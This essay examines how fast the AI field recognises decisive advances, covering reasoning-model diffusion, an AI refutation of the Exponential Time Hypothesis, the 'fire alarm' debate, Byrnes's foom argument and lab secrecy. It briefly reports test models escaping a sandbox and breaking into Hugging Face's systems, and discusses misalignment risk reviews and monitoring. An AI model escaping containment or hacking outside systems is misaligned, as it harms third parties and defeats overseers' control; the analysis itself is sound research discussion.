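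Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of model capability, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The smaller model, o1-mini, scored 136.6, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier model. The best models without this kind of reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini's 6.6-point lead equalled a little over a year of progress at that rate.

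DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview and 142.7 for the full o1 model, which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek also described its training method and let anyone download the model. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February, and by the end of March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of any model. The main rival developers therefore released their reasoning models between four and seven months after OpenAI released its first.

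Rivals moved quickly partly because some of them were already working on similar ideas. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. This fits Christiano's picture of a crowded field, but it doesn't show that a company could copy a completely unfamiliar method in 130 days.

Investors reacted a week after R1's release. On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, fell by about 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors were probably not responding to the reasoning method, which had been public for four months. Their main worry was that DeepSeek had come close to the leading models cheaply, so AI companies might need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares later recovered and reached new highs, which suggests that investors reacted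 quickly but misjudged what the result meant.

Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for models without reasoning. If the new training method behind reasoning models caused most of the difference, it is the closest recent example of a decisive advance, and all the leading developers adopted it quickly. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because developers have since put most of their effort into reasoning models, and models without reasoning might have improved faster with more work.

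### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the quickest of these cases, an AI system produced a mathematical result about 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, the task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Computer scientists had found faster methods than trying every combination, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, and that any method would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number c greater than zero.

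The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of a hypothesis in computer science. The new algorithm still takes a very long time on large problems, but the exponent in its running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of the problem size n as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

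Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The simpler proofs are good evidence of recognition, because simplifying an argument requires understanding it. Specialists in this part of computer science therefore accepted the result within days, even though it contradicted an assumption on which many of them had built their work.

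However, they were recognising a theorem, which is separate from the advance in AI that made it possible. Anybody could check the proof without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model that found it. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. So at least two companies had models capable of this before outsiders saw any proof. Everyone else could infer from the theorem that such models existed, but not how to build one.

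### How far the followers are behind

The gap between the leading developer and the rest gives a rough idea of how fast methods spread. The table measures how far behind a company is by taking its best model and finding how much earlier any company had released a model that scored at least as high. It uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to 2 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score at that point, 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7.

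| Company | Highest-scoring model | Released | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 2.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 6.9 |
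| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.6 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 16.3 |

Most of the lags are between four and eight months, including those of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, Chinese companies known for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The figures are approximate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. The lags also depend on release schedules. Google was ten weeks behind when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it had not improved on that model's score by August, when the same model was nearly eight months behind.

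The leaders have since moved quickly. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, a gain of 11.5 points over Claude Fable 5 in five months. That is about twice the usual pace, so a company that kept to the usual pace would have fallen further behind. Epoch AI wrote on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record. OpenAI could not have copied Anthropic's model within days, so the two companies must have made most of this progress in parallel.

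A lag in scores can be longer or shorter than the time a company takes to recognise a rival's advance. A company may understand the method within weeks and then need months to obtain enough chips and train a model. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so reach a similar score without knowing how the rival got there. The lag is also measured only from the leader's release, which may come long after its own staff knew that the method worked. The table does show that public results have not left most serious competitors years behind.

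### When results are hard to compare

In all three AI cases, the result was public and easy to check, and specialists already trusted the measure of success. The same was true of fission in January 1939. These conditions may explain the quick recognition better than anything about AI researchers or their incentives.

The examples used to support this view are also subject to selection bias. People think of AlexNet and R1 because their rapid spread made them famous, and would not think of a method that worked in 2015 but that nobody took up. Stent's account of the eight years before Avery's DNA result was recognised suggests that such cases exist. They are less likely in AI, where competing companies can make money from a neglected result that improves a product, but no study has counted them.

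The usual measure can miss an improvement, as happened with penicillin. AI Impacts expected the drug to appear as a jump in the treatment of syphilis but found none. By Grace's account, penicillin was hardly more effective than the previous drug for patients who took either one. Its main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take, and there was no ready data on that. Doctors and patients could still tell the difference, but AI researchers might not notice an advance if a new training method improved something that benchmarks measure badly and that only becomes obvious after long use.

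Checking can also be expensive. Almost any computer vision group could afford to repeat AlexNet's training, but training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a method helps only in very large training runs, only a few companies can test it, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. Those companies may prefer to keep a successful test secret.

Research is an important example of work on which models are hard to compare. Suppose a new method made models much better at choosing which experiments to run. Each test would take weeks or months, and experts would disagree about whether the model had chosen well or been lucky. With no score to settle the claim, a rival might reasonably wait for more evidence before changing its plans.

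## The view that there will be no agreed moment at the time

When no score settles a question, researchers judge a result partly by how their colleagues react, and the colleagues may be doing the same. Some people expect this to continue even as the most important advances arrive. They are mostly thinking of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

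People with opposite outlooks on AI hold this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks general AI could destroy humanity, and that anyone who waits for an undeniable sign of it will wait too long. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, expect no such sign because they do not think general AI will be a sharp break with what came before.

### The smoke-filled room

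Yudkowsky's 2017 argument begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while white smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In another version, each student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' finding that only one student in ten reported it, while the other nine kept working for the full six minutes. The differences are large, although the samples are small.

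Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened. Each person stays outwardly calm while checking how the others are reacting, and their calm seems to show that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this, even though he considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. It creates *common knowledge*, because everyone hears it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that no event will do the same for general AI before it exists.

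One reason is that an impressive result always has two possible explanations: AI has moved closer to general intelligence, or the task requires less of it than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned the latter about chess. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay that predicted general AI would take decades, makes the same point about a biology exam. A few years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top mark required substantial reasoning. The language model GPT-4 then did very well, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge. People who "move the goalposts" after such a result may therefore be learning something real about the task. But they could give the same explanation after every success, including the last one before general AI.

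Yudkowsky also cites experts who misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show poor forecasting rather than slow recognition, and Fermi still allowed a 10% chance, which is high for something so dangerous. Yudkowsky's best example of slow recognition is that some respected intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew. But he attributes this partly to slow news, which is much less of an obstacle now.

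### Whether people need an alarm

In *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, and she does not predict that an alarm for general AI will come. But she disputes that fire alarms work mainly through common knowledge, that people need an alarm before they will act, and that the evidence will look much the same until general AI arrives.

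Grace points out that people often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a safety vest told them to go. She thinks alarms work because they wake people who have not noticed the fire, because the noise is unbearable, or because an authority decided long ago that everyone must leave when one rings.

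In her account, concern grows in small steps when there is no alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each reaction makes the next less embarrassing. She gives the example of the ozone layer, which a few people first worried about and investigated. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging it, and this seems to have led several countries to ban them.

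The experiments give Grace some support, because embarrassment does not fully explain the results. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or a "truth gas". In an earlier study, people who heard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did. The presence of other people may therefore change what someone believes, not only what they are willing to admit. If so, an AI researcher might sincerely believe a result is unimportant because colleagues seemed unimpressed, and even an anonymous survey would not reveal the problem.

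The ambiguity of the situation also matters. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. Bystanders intervened about 90% of the time, and were more likely to do so when more of them were present. A fight is easy to recognise, whereas people who see smoke may think it is steam. Computer scientists likewise accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, because the proof left no room for interpretation. The smoke experiment is probably a better guide to advances whose importance is unclear.

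Grace and Yudkowsky are closer in practice than their disagreement about alarms suggests. She suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late, and she wants people to correct for their bias towards inaction. Her main addition is that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone should do when they ring, and could try to do the same for AI with agreed warning signs.

### General AI without a milestone

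In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast general AI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a clear milestone for the scientists building it, because nobody could miss the explosion and it affected the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect general AI to have no such unmistakable moment and no immediate effect.

They sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with each. Some definitions concern effects on the world, such as OpenAI's from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No laboratory test can show that a system meets this definition, because that depends partly on what people allow the system to do. Even a very capable system cannot do all the work of a medical researcher if society does not let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions ask whether a system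 understands and reasons as people do, which is very hard to observe. The most common kind relies on benchmark scores, but developers can raise those without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that the effects of AI depend on adoption, which is slow. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Businesses had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and laws and customs had to adapt. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades. If AI spreads in the same way, nobody can tell on the day of a model's release whether it will transform the economy. They conclude that people will be able to identify general AI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it should not change anyone's plans.

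Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could search the web and use other tools. The economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people were thinking about different kinds of work. As an example of what was still missing, they noted that no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, September 2026) describes a video in which OpenAI's new model booked a tennis court while doing several other jobs. That gap seems to be closing, though a developer's demonstration doesn't show wide adoption.

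### Capability before adoption

The argument from slow adoption is strongest for economic growth, which requires changes in millions of workplaces, and much weaker for harms that a single system or user can cause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software safely, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models was unreleased, so no customer had adopted it when this happened.

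Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had given a similar warning that February in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He says that AI may already have dangerous capabilities and that scientists need to test for them carefully. He also doubts that AGI is the right thing to watch for, because AI can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others. One can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is no single threshold and still think that some capabilities matter as soon as they exist.

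Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that this confuses capability with power. They use "capability" to mean how well a system solves the tasks it is given, and "power" to mean what its surroundings allow it to change. On this reading, the break-in happened because OpenAI had not isolated its models properly. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, takes that position in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, saying that engineers routinely build secure sandboxes. But developers decide how strong a sandbox to build partly by judging what the model can do, so a developer that recognises a capability late may give the model too much power.

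Narayanan and Kapoor allow for an important exception. They doubt that AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, but accept that this view may be wrong, and that some effects could then be sudden even if most industries adopted the results slowly. They therefore support early warning systems for self-improving AI. An AI company could use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise.

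### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it attracted mass attention within days. OpenAI had already been offering developers models trained to follow instructions, using a similar method, since January. Counting from then, the general public took about ten months to notice what specialists could already see. The main change in November was that anyone could try such a model for free in a chat window.

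*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people saw the release as partly a fire alarm, because it raised public awareness and was followed by a significant increase in attention to AI safety. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, since a single event made many people take AI more seriously. But neither the release nor earlier successes at chess, Go and the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation, produced agreement that general AI was near. The timing also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on products, since the public reacted when OpenAI released a convenient one. The release date is therefore weak evidence of when the underlying capability appeared.

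### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days of each other that humanity was already in the *singularity*, usually defined as a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. According to Live Science, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied that "we just are not actually there yet". The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported that Altman said everything was growing exponentially and no single moment felt like a tipping point.

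Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people could identify a singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point. If a measure of capability doubles every year, for example, its level on any date is twice what it was a year earlier and half what it will be a year later. The curve's steepness is therefore no evidence that the present is special. A change in the doubling time would be better evidence, if statistical tests could detect it soon enough.

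The argument resumed on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term.

AGI was once a legal term too. *Why there is no AGI* recounts that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that AGI existed. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. Brockman's remark in September therefore had no effect on the contract, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have recommended.

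Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks general AI arrived with early language models, because people could ask them to do almost anything, even if they did it badly. He and Peter Norvig published this view in 2023. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks a truly general system would need far less text to learn from and far less computing power. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on the result of every test of Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Depending on the definition, general AI arrived by 2023, arrived in 2026 or does not exist yet, so there is no agreed date from which to measure the delay in acceptance.

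Other disagreements are about what AI systems can do, and evidence can settle them. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AI system should do at least as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it AGI. They include making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize and drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. In November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, which is arguably an achievement of Nobel calibre. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that a threshold had "clearly been crossed", but that this was not yet a singularity because people still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies.

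People can recognise a decisive advance without calling it AGI. The day after Astra's release, Bauschard (2026) judged in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the model was a major advance in using computers and acting independently, but had not been shown to be AGI. Fried reports that OpenAI had already acted on a narrower question, delaying the release for more safety testing after finding that Astra's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A similar test for better scientific judgement would be much harder to write, and specialists could disagree for a long time about whether a model had such judgement.

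## The view that a few people will know long before the field

OpenAI learned how well Astra could hack before anyone outside the company did, because its staff tested the model before releasing it. Some people expect a decisive advance to follow the same pattern, possibly with a much longer delay before outsiders find out. A small group could find a powerful approach that other researchers ignore, even if the group publishes everything, because they consider it a dead end. Or a company could make an advance and keep it secret.

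### A powerful approach that others ignore

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest argument that a small group could know about a decisive advance long before the rest of the field. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in AI capability.

Byrnes argues from the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar units. He thinks the cortex works more or less as a single general learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that there is a learning algorithm much better than the ones behind language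 models, and that nobody has found it yet.

He then argues that training such a system would take little computing power. Learning methods differ in how much they achieve with a given amount of computing, so the amount used to train language models is a poor guide to what a very different system would need. He guesses that one graphics card made for computer games would be enough to train a system as capable as a person. This would take about a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and rules based on computing power would miss them.

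The approach would look unimportant for a long time. Investors and other researchers would have little reason to care until it did something language models could not, and language models can already do a great deal. Byrnes compares the approach to probabilistic programming, a technique that has a few good benchmark results, some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but that most AI researchers ignore.

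He thinks that once the approach produced something impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would turn it into a *superintelligence*, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. His upper estimate for how long this would take is two years, enough time for 15 people to do 30 person-years of work. His lower estimate is zero, because a single training run might reach both impressive results and superintelligence in the same week.

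Byrnes argues that language models are useful early because they learn mostly by imitating human text, but that this also limits them to roughly what people already know. He thinks a system that had to work everything out for itself would be useless for much longer, but would then need little extra work to pass human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The new system's developers could also make it faster, enlarge it and run many copies. He expects no public release before superintelligence, and perhaps not much internal use either.

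Computer vision researchers took one to two years to accept AlexNet, even though they could easily check it. If Byrnes is right about the timing and AI researchers are no quicker next time, a superintelligence could exist before most of the field has accepted the method behind it.

### Separating the argument from the guesses

Byrnes presents most of his numbers as guesses, and he introduces his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno". The brain is evidence that a better algorithm exists, but not of how much computing power the first working version would need or how much work would then remain. If the remaining work took 3,000 person-years instead of 30, the developers would have to hire hundreds of people, and rivals would probably hear about it.

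The guess about computing power also matters, because it affects who could afford to build such a system. In the discussion below the post, one participant puts the computing that a person's brain does in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. That is some fifteen times Byrnes's figure, but a small company could still pay for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, thinks early versions might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. At the same price per FLOP, training one would cost about $200 million, which only a few large companies could afford.

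According to another reply, the brain may not be evidence of anything undiscovered. The reply quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that existing AI models have already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. It also cites several alternatives to the standard language model architecture, which do about as well as the original but not much better. This suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than Byrnes thinks. Byrnes's best evidence against this is how differently children learn. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language have invented one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, and he doubts that a language model trained without any language could do the same.

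### Why nobody would have found it already

One objection, a version of Christiano's argument from competition, is that with so much money at stake somebody would already have found a much better approach. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These examples are weak evidence about AI, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases. He also mentions nuclear chain reactions, which physicists could not have produced much earlier because they did not yet understand the nucleus. He suggests that AI researchers may be missing a similar piece of understanding.

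His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. Mathematicians had been offered a million dollars and fame for a proof. He argued that their failure did not mean the proof had to be long or complicated, because some ideas are simple in hindsight but take a long time to find. His point is still fair now that a proof exists, because finding it took 167 years. However, AI systems helped to find it, which is a problem for another part of his argument.

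### Whether weaker versions would give a warning

Greenblatt mainly objects that a weak version of the new approach would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, so its early benefits would look like ordinary progress. He expects that somebody would use a far larger computer to train a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

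He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a thirty-page guide, but developers needed years to get from the first models to today's. He estimates that even in Go, a self-taught program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from skilled amateur to far beyond the best human player. Byrnes accepts that his system would work badly at first, but he thinks this stage would be short and unimpressive. He also thinks that adding imitation would hold the system back.

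Evolution provides another argument for a gradual rise. It built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful by itself. If the brain depends on, say, twenty separate innovations, researchers who discovered some of them should get a moderately capable AI, which others would notice. A counterargument in the same discussion compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers copying the brain could likewise discover its parts in an order that gave no useful results until the end.

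Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) against a different view, that general AI must be far away because it needs a new approach. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if the last major new approach arrived T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t / (T + t). The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important approach within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The method is very rough, and the answer depends on which past events count as major.

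He thinks the leading companies will not risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, then use the enormous computing power they already own to train the one that worked. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to large training runs, which they would not have to do again.

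Alexander therefore agrees with Byrnes that the companies may neglect a good idea for as long as language models improve. But he expects the new approach to carry on from where language models stopped, and the companies to recognise it within months because they will be looking for it. If Byrnes is right, a small group would finish its work while language models were still improving, so the companies might never start looking. Language models improved rapidly throughout 2026, which gave the companies little reason to look.

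### What the results of 2026 show about language models

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never become superintelligent, whatever further training they received. He also expected researchers to keep using them much as they use a search engine or a programming tool. The results of late 2026 are strong evidence against this second prediction. One of Anthropic's internal models found the central algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, and AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both results went beyond existing human knowledge, which he had described as a natural ceiling for systems that learn by imitation. He cannot easily reply that the systems involved were not language models, because his definition includes models with further training and tools.

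His larger claim is still open. His example of something current AI could not do was founding a company and bringing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Proofs are a poor test of this, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks where success is easy to check, and a proof is much easier to check than a business plan. But someone who expected language models to be no more than useful tools in mathematics should now be less confident about what these models cannot do elsewhere.

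The results also affect who would find out first. If language models can do original research, they may discover the better algorithm themselves. Byrnes said he was not sure he cared about this, because the danger would be the same afterwards. But it matters considerably for recognition, because the strongest models belong to a few companies, which use them before anyone else can. Employees of those companies would probably know first.

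### How long companies have kept advances to themselves

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. In September 2022 its staff showed the model to Bill Gates, who watched it correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a biology exam. Almost nobody else knew that a model could do this. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, partly because of competition. Google and Anthropic released models of similar ability in early 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

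The gap for reasoning models was longer, though parts of the secret leaked. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and had made some researchers optimistic. In July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Rivals therefore had almost ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on something like this, but the reports did not reveal the method. DeepSeek finished its own model 130 days after the release, which looks less impressive given that it was also fourteen months after the first leak.

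Companies also hold back papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for publishing "strategic" research on generative AI. OpenAI's main rivals took about that long to follow its first reasoning models. If DeepMind delayed publishing a method and did not use it in a product, even attentive outsiders could remain unaware of it for the full six months.

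Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, they held a 24-hour safety review before letting employees use a model widely. Anthropic made the first early version available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

| Advance | Earliest date that insiders demonstrably knew | Announcement or release | Gap |
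|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: training ends | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | 22 November 2023: Reuters reports the project | 12 September 2024 | At least 295 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: internal use begins | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |

Knowledge of the model stayed inside the company for those 42 days. Even after the announcement, most researchers could not try it, because Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic also did not publish the research behind it. It attributed the model's unusually large improvement to advances by its human researchers and said the details were too sensitive to share, although it gave outside reviewers some more information. Specialists could therefore see that Anthropic's research had worked without learning what the advances were.

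These gaps are all shorter than a year, which is not very long compared with the delays in the history of science. But the table can include only gaps that have ended, so it would miss an advance that a company is still hiding. Companies normally want to sell their best models, which limits how long they keep them secret. They would have a stronger reason to keep a model secret if it were worth more to them for doing research than as a product.

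There is one direct measurement of such a hidden lead, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called "Model 2". Anthropic judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than its released Mythos 5, though worse in some areas. Anthropic was therefore not hiding a large jump in finished models at that date, but it could still have had an important method at an earlier stage.

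### When insiders misjudge their own model

This view assumes that people inside a lab know how capable their model is. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that they may need months to find out. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full history made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

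Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims. An investigation like this can find contributions that people overrated but not ones they missed, so it does not show that insiders generally exaggerate. In the same document, Anthropic admits to oversights, discovered late in testing, that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Staff also disagreed with one another. Of 18 who answered a survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale.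 The company concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. So an employee who used Mythos Preview every day in March could reasonably have called it either a turning point or a very good assistant.

Insiders can also miss things about their own systems for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in its screening for chemical and biological weapons.

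### What outside reviewers see, and when

Independent reviewers could shorten the time between a company's discovery and everyone else's. The best example so far is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic published its assessment of the 15 July models on 14 August, and METR reviewed parts of it that autumn.

The first review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the date that the claims described. It covered the risk that the models would act against their developers' wishes with catastrophic results. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other access, and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers tentatively agreed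 that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version had lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring, a conclusion that readers of the public version could not have reached independently.

METR had much more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.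 The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

The public learned of this on 5 November from reports including Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's account in August had been more reassuring. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

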